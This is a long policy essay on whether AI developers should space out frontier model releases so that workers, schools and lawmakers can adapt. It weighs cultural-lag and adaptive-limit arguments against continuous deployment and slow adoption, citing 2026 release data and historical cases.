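# Societal adaptation time as a reason for spacing frontier AI releases

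## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and release them to the public and to paying customers. Each release gives those customers new abilities, which now range from drafting investment memos to finding security holes in other people's software. Everyone else then has to adjust. Workers learn new skills or change jobs, schools rethink how they set and mark work, lawmakers write rules, and security teams fix the weak points that a new model can find. Some people argue that these adjustments take longer than the time companies now leave between models, and that companies should therefore space out their releases. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

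Researchers usually call society's adjustment to AI adaptation, and they define it fairly narrowly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and how far it has spread. The paper compares this to climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and adjusting to a warmer climate is adaptation. It also gives the example of British roads, where pedestrian deaths fell because pedestrians grew more careful and because of speed limits and safety campaigns. The paper deals only with harms, but the argument for spacing releases also covers benefits, since a school that learns to teach well with AI has adapted just as much as one that has stopped its pupils cheating with it.

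Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Each new level of AI capability calls for changes in skills, rules, institutions and defences.
2. People and institutions need time to make those changes.
3. The next level now arrives sooner than it used to, often before the changes are complete.
4. Adjusting to several levels at once does harm that adjusting to them one at a time would avoid.
5. Longer intervals between releases would reduce that harm.

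If all five premises hold, developers have a reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on numbers that the premises leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that a profession needs two years to absorb a new level of capability and that a new level arrives every six months. Four levels then arrive during one adjustment period. Doubling the interval to a year reduces this to two, and only an interval of two years or more eliminates the overlap. So a modest delay could help a group that adapts in months but do very little for one that adapts in decades.

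Overlap may also do less harm than premise 4 implies. A firm that never adopted one generation of models can go straight to the latest, so it adjusts once, while a firm that adopted both adjusts twice. The argument depends most on premise 5, because that premise contains two further assumptions. It assumes that people keep adapting while the next model is held back, and that the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. Someone who doubts either assumption can accept the earlier premises and still reject the conclusion.

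### Training, internal use, release and adoption

Slowing AI down can mean at least four things. A developer can train its next model later or with less computing power. It can finish training the model but limit how its own staff use it. It can let staff use the model freely but keep it from the public. Or the public can have access to the model but adopt it slowly because of cost, habit or law. The spacing argument is about public release, though its supporters sometimes write as if the other three would slow down too.

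Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a good example of why that need not happen. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent several months examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. Its November 2026 report, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. METR attributed most of the speed-up, with significant uncertainty, to Anthropic's own heavy use of AI in research. Part of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models, and thezvi argues that the speed-up is much harder to see in the public models alone.

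If Anthropic had held back its public models for another six months that year, it could have kept training models and using them internally. METR's estimate suggests that this internal use was helping to build the next models. A release hold on its own might therefore widen the gap between the public models and the developer's most advanced ones. METR's figures have a serious limitation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot check it. But a hold could widen the gap whether internal use sped up the work by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

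A release can be partial. According to Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and most organisations that want it must first pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer can therefore delay one function of a model for a long time while releasing another immediately.

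Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through a chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm follows and then a wider impact. They class staged release, which acts on the spread, with measures that change what AI exists and who can get it. Adaptation acts only on the later links. Spacing releases also acts on the spread, but people defend it because it gives society time to adapt, so it can fail if the delay does not hold or if nobody uses the time.

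They give reasons to doubt that delays of this kind will last long. By one estimate they cite, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, more developers reach any given level, and an agreement among the few leading developers covers fewer of the models people use. If the leaders delay a release, society gains at most the time it takes others to catch up.

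### Time to make a model safe and time to adjust to it

People give two different reasons for delaying a model's release, often together. One is that the developer needs time to make the model safe, which means finding out whether it pursues unintended goals, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and securing it against theft. The other is that society needs time to adjust even to a safe model.

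In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, raises two concerns. He writes that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress", and that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. He also wants lawmakers to act "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". He compares their position to what Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. Only the first concern is about the model itself, because AI capabilities could outpace lawmakers even if the model behaved perfectly.

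If a model did exactly what its developer intended and refused every harmful request, the developer's safety work would no longer be a reason for delay, but society could still need time to adapt. A bookkeeper could still lose her clients to it, and an examination board would still have to deal with coursework that any pupil can generate at home. Bernardi and colleagues observe in a footnote that compensation larger than the lost wages could leave displaced workers better off, at least financially. A government would have to provide that remedy, since further testing by the developer would not compensate anyone.

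Cybercrime illustrates both kinds of work. In spear phishing, a criminal sends an email tailored to one victim to get into a company's systems. A developer that trains its model to refuse to write such emails is doing safety work, while a company that trains its staff to spot them and lets only a few people open its most sensitive files is adapting. The two overlap somewhat, because society also has to adapt to the results of safety work that developers did badly or skipped. Some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models whose parameters they can download, and thieves may steal a model.

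A developer that needs time to make a model safe can set itself a test and stop waiting when the model passes. Lehane describes how OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, for GPT-6 Astra, a model of September 2026, before widening use even among its own staff. No comparable test exists to show when a labour market or a school system has adapted, and no single body could run one. The subject here is only the time society needs to adjust to a model that is already safe to use. Arguments for a pause until developers can control their models raise other questions and depend on other evidence.

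### The pace in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to the dates published with the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the six releases were an average of 57 days apart. Anthropic released its main models more often, roughly every 40 days: Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, then Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and several lighter Flash models through the summer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October, Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November, so all three companies released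 new flagships within ten days. Including smaller models and Meta's, the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 releases from the four companies by 18 November, or nearly one a week, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, is a better guide to how much there is to adapt to than the number of releases, since many releases are small steps. Epoch AI reported that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. A later Epoch AI calculation, which starts from the first "reasoning" models of September 2024 (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), gives 14 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software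 engineering*, GPT-6 Astra reached 166. At 15 points a year, the frontier would move 30 points while an institution took two years to adapt, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

In the same data, the top score rose 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, in four steps of 0.8 to 3.2 points. If developers had kept training at the same rate but released only once a year, the public would have faced a single jump of about 15 points. Releasing less often is different from slowing progress, and anyone arguing for spacing has to specify which they want.

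The evidence for premise 3 also depends on which dates are compared. The frontier moves about twice as fast as it did in 2023, but on Epoch's figures it has climbed in close to a straight line since late 2024, so new levels were not arriving noticeably sooner in mid-2026 than in 2025. METR's report points to a second acceleration, at Anthropic, where scores on the company's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, instead reads the public scores as showing that OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up once, by a similar factor, in late 2025. On that view, Anthropic was catching up with a change OpenAI had already made, and the industry has doubled its speed only once. This is a forum comment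 on sparse data, but it fits the public record at least as well as the more alarming reading that the industry has doubled its speed twice.

Index points are also an imperfect measure of what society has to cope with. Epoch tested six models, including the two that lead its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can gain many points before it changes a particular office's daily work.

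### Four positions

Some people want longer intervals between releases so that workers, schools and lawmakers can finish adjusting to one level of capability before they meet the next. Others favor frequent small releases because they think people adjust mainly to what they can use, and absorb many small steps more easily than a few large ones. A third group would rely on slow adoption instead of spacing releases, because in their view firms and public bodies take up new technology so slowly that society meets it gradually whatever the release dates. Still others would give security teams and other defenders a head start on each dangerous capability, using what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

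## The case for longer intervals between releases

### Cultural lag and the rate of change

The worry that society cannot keep up with its own inventions is at least a century old. In *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922), the Columbia University sociologist William Fielding Ogburn called this problem cultural lag. He separated the things people make and use, such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people live with those things. The two depend on each other but do not change together. He argued that a new machine usually comes first, and then "there frequently is a delay" before the law or the school system catches up, during which people live by rules that suited the old conditions.

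Ogburn illustrated this with the American forests. Early settlers had more trees than they could use and needed farmland, so burning the forest and planting between the stumps made sense. In the decades after the Civil War, the population was larger, factories needed timber, and whole regions were losing their trees and soil. Ogburn thought the country should have begun large-scale conservation by about 1875, but it did not start until 1904 at the earliest, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. He admitted that both dates were hard to fix. The first is a judgement about when people ought to have acted, and the second is disputable because one could argue that the country had still not fully adopted conservation when he was writing. Anyone who tries to measure how long society takes to adapt to an AI model has the same two problems.

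Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay. People grow attached to existing ways of doing things and press others to conform. An institution also has to fit several things at once. Women's position in society had to suit both industry and the family. Industry changed but the family did not, so women's position changed more slowly than industry alone would have required. Schools face a similar constraint with AI. A teacher could replace take-home essays within a term, but her pupils still have to pass public exams and satisfy universities, which change on their own timetables.

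The part of Ogburn's theory most relevant to the spacing of releases is his account of faster invention. If inventions continue to speed up, he wrote, "the cultural lags will pile up even more than at the present time". He thought the lags might accumulate until people cleared them all at once, in what would probably be called a revolution.

But Ogburn wanted to speed up adjustment rather than slow down invention, which he doubted anyone could do much about. He had collected many cases of people independently making the same discovery, and concluded that an invention becomes highly probable once the necessary knowledge exists, whoever makes it. He called the idea of steering social evolution at will "a grandiose dream". On that view, if a company holds back a model, a competitor will probably release a similar one.

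The case for slowing the change itself comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, whose example in *The Great Transformation* (1944) was the English enclosures. Landowners fenced off fields and common land and turned cropland into sheep pasture. This supplied the wool trade, on which English industry later grew, but it also destroyed villagers' houses and jobs and reduced the local food supply. The Tudor and early Stuart monarchs tried to stop it with laws and royal courts. Landowners evaded the laws, sometimes by ploughing a single furrow across a field to pass it off as cropland, and enclosure went ahead anyway. Nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws had been useless.

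Polanyi argued that a policy that fails to stop a change may still succeed in slowing it, and that the rate is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". People often cannot choose the direction, he added, but they may well be able to choose the rate. During the enclosures, whether villagers could adjust "without fatally damaging their substance" and find work in the trades that the change had opened up depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment". In his account, England withstood the enclosures because the Crown slowed the process "until it became socially bearable". Some 150 years later the Industrial Revolution had no similar brake, and labouring families crowded into slums in the new factory towns.

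The enclosures are weaker evidence for delay than Polanyi suggests. He concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they saved the country by slowing it. The Crown also gave relief to villagers who lost their land, so even if royal policy did help England cope, the relief may have helped more than the delay.

According to CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), a commentary from an Ottawa policy-studies centre, scholars of international political economy seldom take up Polanyi's idea about rate. The economist Joseph Stiglitz did so in his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book. His modern example is Russia after communism, where reformers created a market economy before the government had built the laws and institutions a market needs. The economy shrank by almost half, and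 the poverty rate rose from 2% to nearly 50%. Rapid change, he wrote, destroys old safety nets before people have developed new ones. He objects to the order of events as much as the speed, so a slower reform would have helped Russia only if the government had used the time to write the laws.

The modern case for spacing AI releases draws on Ogburn for its account of the problem and on Polanyi for its solution. At first sight, that solution seems more likely to work for AI than it was in Tudor England. The Crown had to restrain thousands of landowners through juries that the landowners could pack with their own servants, whereas a few companies decide when the most capable AI models are released.

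### An adaptive limit

In 2023, the year an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, a contributor to the forum LessWrong made a quantitative, economic version of the argument. The contributor proposed that an economy has an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which it can adjust to new technology, and that exceeding it adds serious risks and no extra benefit. The contributor argued that AI was already exceeding this limit and should therefore slow down.

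The limit exists because an economy takes time to return to balance. Contracts hold wages and jobs in place, and firms are slow to change their prices. The author traced what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and then stopped. Some workers would do more in the same hours, and others would do the same work in fewer. Firms would sell more, their costs would fall, and competition would push prices down. Businesses that could not have made a profit before would start up. After some years, people would have more money, better goods and more free time. Most of the gain comes near the end of this process, so the author saw little point in disturbing it halfway through.

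The author put the length of the process at 5 to 10 years, on the basis of how long various things last:

| What sets the pace | Author's figure |
|---|---|
| A university education | 3–6 years |
| Time between job changes | 5–10 years |
| Re-election of politicians | 5–10 years |
| Survival of a company that no longer suits the economy | 5–10 years |
| A large government project | 2–10 years |

The author called these figures a "rough intuition" and offered no data for them. Most national politicians face voters more often than every five years. The figures also measure different things. The length of a degree gives some indication of how soon graduates with new skills can enter the workforce, but most workers finished their education long ago and will not go back. The estimate of 5 to 10 years is plausible for some kinds of adjustment, but the table does not establish it for the economy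 as a whole.

GPT-4 reached the public about three months after ChatGPT, inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. One author argued that automation was held back by the time firms take to reorganise and lay people off, which a better chatbot would not shorten. Three months is very short on that scale of 5 to 10 years, and the author concluded that OpenAI could have waited until some time between 2028 and 2033 without any loss to society.

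The author noted that the standard theory of gains from technology applies only when an economy is near balance, and concluded from this that a faster pace brings no gain at all. That conclusion is too strong, because the theory's limits don't rule out a gain. One commenter objected that a much better model would change the work of programmers and researchers within a month. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the early benefits of the next model go to a fairly small group and are smaller than the harm from hurrying everyone else.

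The author lists unemployment, inflation, inequality, fraud, misinformation and, at the extreme, human extinction as harms. Extinction is a different kind of risk from the others. Giving workers more time to retrain does little to prevent it, and the argument about adaptation is stronger without it.

To keep AI below the limit, the paper proposes capping growth in the computing power used in training at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ calculations and released it on 15 March 2023. Under the cap, it would have come out on 29 March 2029, because the computing power allowed in early 2023 would have been about a sixteenth of what OpenAI used.

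The author credited the figure of 0.2 to private correspondence with Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and did not derive it from the adjustment period of 5 to 10 years. The two are consistent if a new level means a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compute grows tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten, so society would meet one new level per adjustment period. Anyone using that definition would have to defend it, and a different one would produce a different cap.

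A cap on computing power is also an indirect limit on what models can do. Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost after two years. If that is right, the cost fell by half an order of magnitude a year, more than twice the rate at which the cap would let compute grow. Some of that saving may have come from cheaper chips. But if developers learn to get more from each calculation, capability can rise quickly while compute rises slowly. The cap would also not fix the interval between releases, since a developer could obey it and still release a slightly better model every month.

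### Ten adjustments at once

The size of Ogburn's pile of unfinished adjustments is easy to calculate for AI if the rates are constant. Suppose society needs five years to absorb each new level of capability and a new level arrives every six months. By the end of the fifth year, ten levels have arrived and society has only just absorbed the first. If it can adjust to all of them at the same time, the pile then stays at ten, because society finishes one adjustment each time a new level arrives.

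Some institutions, such as a ministry with one team of drafters or an examination board that revises its syllabus in a fixed cycle, can handle only one change at a time, and they do much worse. After five years, such an institution has dealt with one level out of ten. After ten years it has dealt with two out of twenty, and the other eighteen are waiting or out of date. Its backlog keeps growing unless the interval between releases is at least as long as the time it needs for each change.

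Both calculations assume that each level requires its own adjustment. If people can skip levels (leapfrogging), the number of adjustments falls sharply. The person who proposed the adaptive limit also partly relaxed this assumption in replies to commenters, guessing that GPT-3.5 might move about 10% of labour to different work and that GPT-4 would move a further 4%. If every later level were also only 40% as disruptive as the first, the first ten levels would amount to fewer than five full adjustments, which is still a lot to make at once.

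The assumption that each release makes society adapt again is most plausible when a new model does a new kind of thing. A law written for chatbots that answer questions may be no use for regulating AI agents that spend money on a customer's behalf, so the legislature has to start again. The assumption is least plausible when the new model does the same job with fewer mistakes. An office that has learned to check an AI's summaries of legal documents does not need a new procedure when the summaries improve.

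The same replies included a more modest reason for spacing, which the author described as flattening the curve. If 14% of labour has to move, it is better for this to happen over 5 to 10 years than over three months, since mass unemployment is itself harmful. Spread over five years, 14% comes to just under 3% a year. But this fits badly with the author's argument that GPT-4 could wait because firms lay people off over years. If so, the layoffs are already spread out, and the release date has much less effect on how many people lose their jobs in a given month. Longer intervals would protect workers only if at least some firms act quickly when a better model appears.

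Speed may also affect what firms do with AI. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes two ways a firm can introduce it. The firm can replace its staff, which produces revenue sooner but does great social damage, or it can redesign the work and retrain people, which takes longer but keeps jobs. AI companies that have spent heavily on computing power need revenue soon, so they have a reason to favour replacement. Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. In this account, a slowdown in building data centres helps by giving firms more time to choose redesign and retraining.

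If that is right, Polanyi's rate and direction of change are connected, because a slower change could end with more people in work. The columnist argues for this but gives no measurements, and also reports that most businesses are adopting AI slowly and can use only modest capabilities so far. The pressure to replace staff quickly is therefore more the columnist's prediction than something already widespread.

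### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies made versions of this argument on stage together at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would have all the cognitive abilities of a person by the end of the decade. Even on that timeline, he said, it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace", so that "we can get this right societally". He added that this would require coordination. The quotations come from the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript of the session.

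Hassabis told the news site Semafor something similar that month. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports his view that shortages of memory chips and companies' growing secrecy about their research were holding AI back. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Hassabis said, because people had so much to think through, from commercial questions to philosophical ones. Both times he was talking about the pace of AI progress, and he did not say how far apart releases should be.

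At Davos, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline to his own, in which he expected AI to outdo people at nearly everything within one to two years, or perhaps a little longer. He accepted that labour markets adapt, as they did when workers moved from farms to factories and then to offices, but feared that AI would improve so fast that within one to five years "it will overwhelm our ability to adapt". Asked why he did not slow down, he said that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the pace would be a matter for him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could agree on it.

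By September Amodei was making a different case for slowing down, which was to give companies time to make models safe rather than to give society time to adjust to them. In his essay calling on the industry to slow down, he said that a slower pace was worthwhile only if companies used the time to strengthen their safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he wanted them to spend it on better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

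Several people who backed a slowdown did so because of safety risks, so not all of them should be counted as supporters of giving society more time to adapt. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, backs a slowdown because the risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain. It notes that two former US Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, had called for a treaty with China on grounds of safety, not jobs or income distribution. It also mentions the suspicion, which applies to any such proposal, that the leading companies may want a rest from an expensive race, or a cartel.

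Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates came closer to the argument about adaptation in a post he published in August. He wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he did not think one was feasible. According to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft Co-Founder*, he worried that the people who need the most time to adapt have the least. One of his examples is a $20-an-hour worker who loses her job to a robot that can do it for $10. He expected AI to transform law, medicine, software and factory work within a decade, whereas earlier changes on that scale had taken generations. His own proposals, however, would help society adapt without delaying new models. He suggested reserving some jobs for people and making companies that replace workers with robots pay towards the cost.

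The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, also warns that governments, companies, schools and families are struggling to keep pace, but he asks people to give more attention to the questions AI raises about work and identity. Of those who spoke up late in 2026, the conservative writer Brad Littlejohn, in *Society Is Not Software*, went furthest. He objects to the companies' practice of releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it in the next one. He argues that this works for ordinary software, but that a society is much easier to break than to repair, and that the companies are experimenting on children, among others. He takes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, the principle that whoever wants to change things has to prove the change is safe.

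Polanyi proposed a similar rule, that if the immediate effect of a change is harmful, people should treat the final effect as harmful until somebody shows otherwise. This rule can justify a wait even when nobody knows how long adaptation takes, which is its main advantage over the argument from an adaptive limit. But it doesn't help decide how long to wait unless its supporters can say what evidence would satisfy them.

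## The case against fixed intervals: small steps and slow adoption

Requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it assumes that somebody can find out in advance what it will do to society. The best-known argument that nobody can is in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which explains the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan without trying the systems out.

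### Learning from each release

OpenAI agrees with the people who want longer intervals that people, policymakers and institutions need time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation. It wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, but it expected the releases themselves to make the transition gradual. People try a model, find out what it does well and badly, and work out what they want from it "while the stakes are relatively low", so they have some experience when the next model arrives. If a company kept its models private until it had something far better, society might have only one chance to get things right.

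OpenAI accepts that adaptation takes time but rejects the conclusion that developers should wait, because it thinks time helps only if people spend it with the technology. A teacher who has dealt with one chatbot in her classroom for a year has learned things about her pupils that no announcement of the next chatbot could teach her. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's commentary on OpenAI's statement, argues that unemployment and misinformation are likewise easier to prepare for when there are real AI systems to think about.

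The argument supports small steps, which are compatible with a slow pace. If a developer's models improve by 15 index points a year, releasing one every two months gives steps of 2.5 points. If they improved by 5 points a year, releasing one every six months would give steps of the same size, and people would have three times as long with each model. OpenAI's reasoning is an objection only to holding back finished models while training continues at full speed, since that makes the eventual step larger.

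OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In the same statement, it says that slowing down at critical points will probably be important, and that even if technical safety did not require it, "slowing down may be important to give society enough time to adapt". It also suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. The LessWrong contributor who proposed an adaptive limit wanted the same kind of cap, and on this point differs from OpenAI mainly about when to impose it.

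OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the drawbacks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. Its examples of drawbacks were helping malicious users, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. It did not say how it would measure any of these, so outsiders cannot check whether its 2026 releases, which came 57 days apart on average, still met this condition.

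OpenAI's later statements keep the argument and add to it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI came to see AGI as the result of steady, incremental improvements, and preferred learning about safety from working systems to planning for theoretical scenarios. The Decoder remarked that this view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a good reason to seek evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI accepted that the economic transition might be very difficult in some ways and that the "socioeconomic contract" might have to change, but it expected widely shared abundance to make people's lives much better. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI also supports wide access because it lets more of the world help build defences.

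OpenAI did slow down in 2026, but over safety rather than society's ability to adapt. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company locked down GPT-6 Astra in August after deciding that the model might have reached a critical level of capability, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release the model soon. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. His reason was that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He was talking about models that developers cannot yet control, so we can infer little from his statement about how OpenAI would treat a safe model that was merely hard for society to absorb.

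### Adoption that takes years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion to OpenAI for a different reason. OpenAI thinks people adapt because they start using each model soon after it comes out, while Narayanan and Kapoor think society has time to adapt because most organisations don't adopt models that quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world profoundly, but over decades.

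*Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on the essay, describes four steps between the laboratory and the effect on society. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models; companies build products with it; people and firms choose to use the products; and organisations change their procedures and structures, and societies change their laws and norms, to make the most of them. An insurance company could buy access to a new model on the day of its release, but it would still have to test the model on its own claims, satisfy its regulator and reorganise its claims handlers' work, and a better model does little to shorten most of that.

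In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people confuse access to a capability with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared the 40% of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5–3.5% of work hours in which they used it. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive.

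These figures are old for AI, but surveys from 2026 show a similar pattern. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The best score on the Epoch index, rising at 15 points a year, would have gained 10 points over the same eight months. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings was flat at 37%.

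The Census figure is the stronger evidence that firms are slow, because it comes from the same question asked repeatedly. But because most firms are small, the share of workers whose employer uses AI could be higher. McKinsey's earnings figure is harder to interpret. It fits the claim that firms need years to reorganise before a new tool pays off, but it would also fit AI changing work quickly while competition passed the savings on to customers. A company can lay off staff without reporting higher earnings, and the effects within the 37% could be growing even while the share of firms stays flat.

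If organisations take years to absorb a model, holding it back for six months gives them little extra time to adapt. They also lose little from the wait, because they would have barely begun to use the model in those six months. This is why the LessWrong contributor could start from the same slow adoption and reach the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI might as well have waited years to release GPT-4. Slow adoption therefore makes a short hold less important to firms, so any case for or against it has to rest on other grounds.

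A hold might deprive developers of information they get from real use. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra restates Narayanan's version of this argument to him. On this view, a self-driving car or an AI system that books travel has to fail in real conditions before its developer can correct it. The developer must wait for those failures, and customers may be reluctant to take part in the meantime. If Narayanan is right, such a product cannot improve much faster than people are willing to use it. A model kept in the laboratory would miss that experience, although the laboratory's staff could still use it for research.

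The two objections to spacing are also in tension. OpenAI's argument assumes that people use each model before the next one arrives, but if fewer than 1% of users tried a "thinking" model on a given day, very few were learning from it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to "think", and use of thinking models rose dramatically. The change was therefore abrupt for many users, even though OpenAI had made the capability available in small steps. The episode also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption by changing its product.

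### Skipping a generation

The previous section's calculation of ten unfinished adjustments assumed society must adjust to each level of capability separately. Commenters on the adaptive-limit post disputed this. One noted that GPT-4's economic effects would unfold over the same years as ChatGPT's, and doubted that adapting to both would take longer than adapting to ChatGPT alone. The effects would be larger, and firms would not have spent money in the meantime on procedures for a weaker tool. Another said developing countries skip landlines, and that no company starting in 2024 would install GPT-2, then GPT-3, then GPT-4.

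The commenter who made the point about GPT-4 also gave examples of when a jump works and when it doesn't. A modern tank would have been useless to the ancient Romans because they lacked too much of what it depends on. But NASA in 1960 could have used a crate of programmable calculators almost at once, because its engineers already knew mathematics and programming. A crate of laptops would have been more useful still, though it would have taken a bit longer to master. Similarly, an accountancy firm with digital records could probably go from no AI to the latest model, while one with paper records would have other work to do first.

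The commenter cited Europe and Japan, which rebuilt after the Second World War with more modern factories and steel mills than America had, and expected skipping to be easier with AI because the supplier runs the software and customers can switch models cheaply. The post's author replied that the first countries to industrialise suffered severe shocks, which would have been milder if the change had taken about twice as long. Countries that followed also had shocks, but they could copy the solutions along with the machines. This argument is strong for a firm that goes straight to a model released last month, since it has no earlier adopters' mistakes to learn from. It is weaker for a firm that is content with last year's model.

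Skipping a generation also avoids only some of the disruption. An economy that went straight to GPT-4 would retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures once instead of twice. But it would still have to move the 14% of labour that the author guessed the two models would together shift, and it might do so all at once. Employers would get most of the benefit of skipping, and a worker who lost her job to the newer model would be no better off for it.

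A firm that skips a model generation has to wait for the next one, and rapid releases give it a reason to keep waiting, because a better model is always a few weeks away. This is less of a problem when switching models is easy, since the firm can build its procedures around one model and replace it later, as long as the new model does the same job.

### Consumers and attackers

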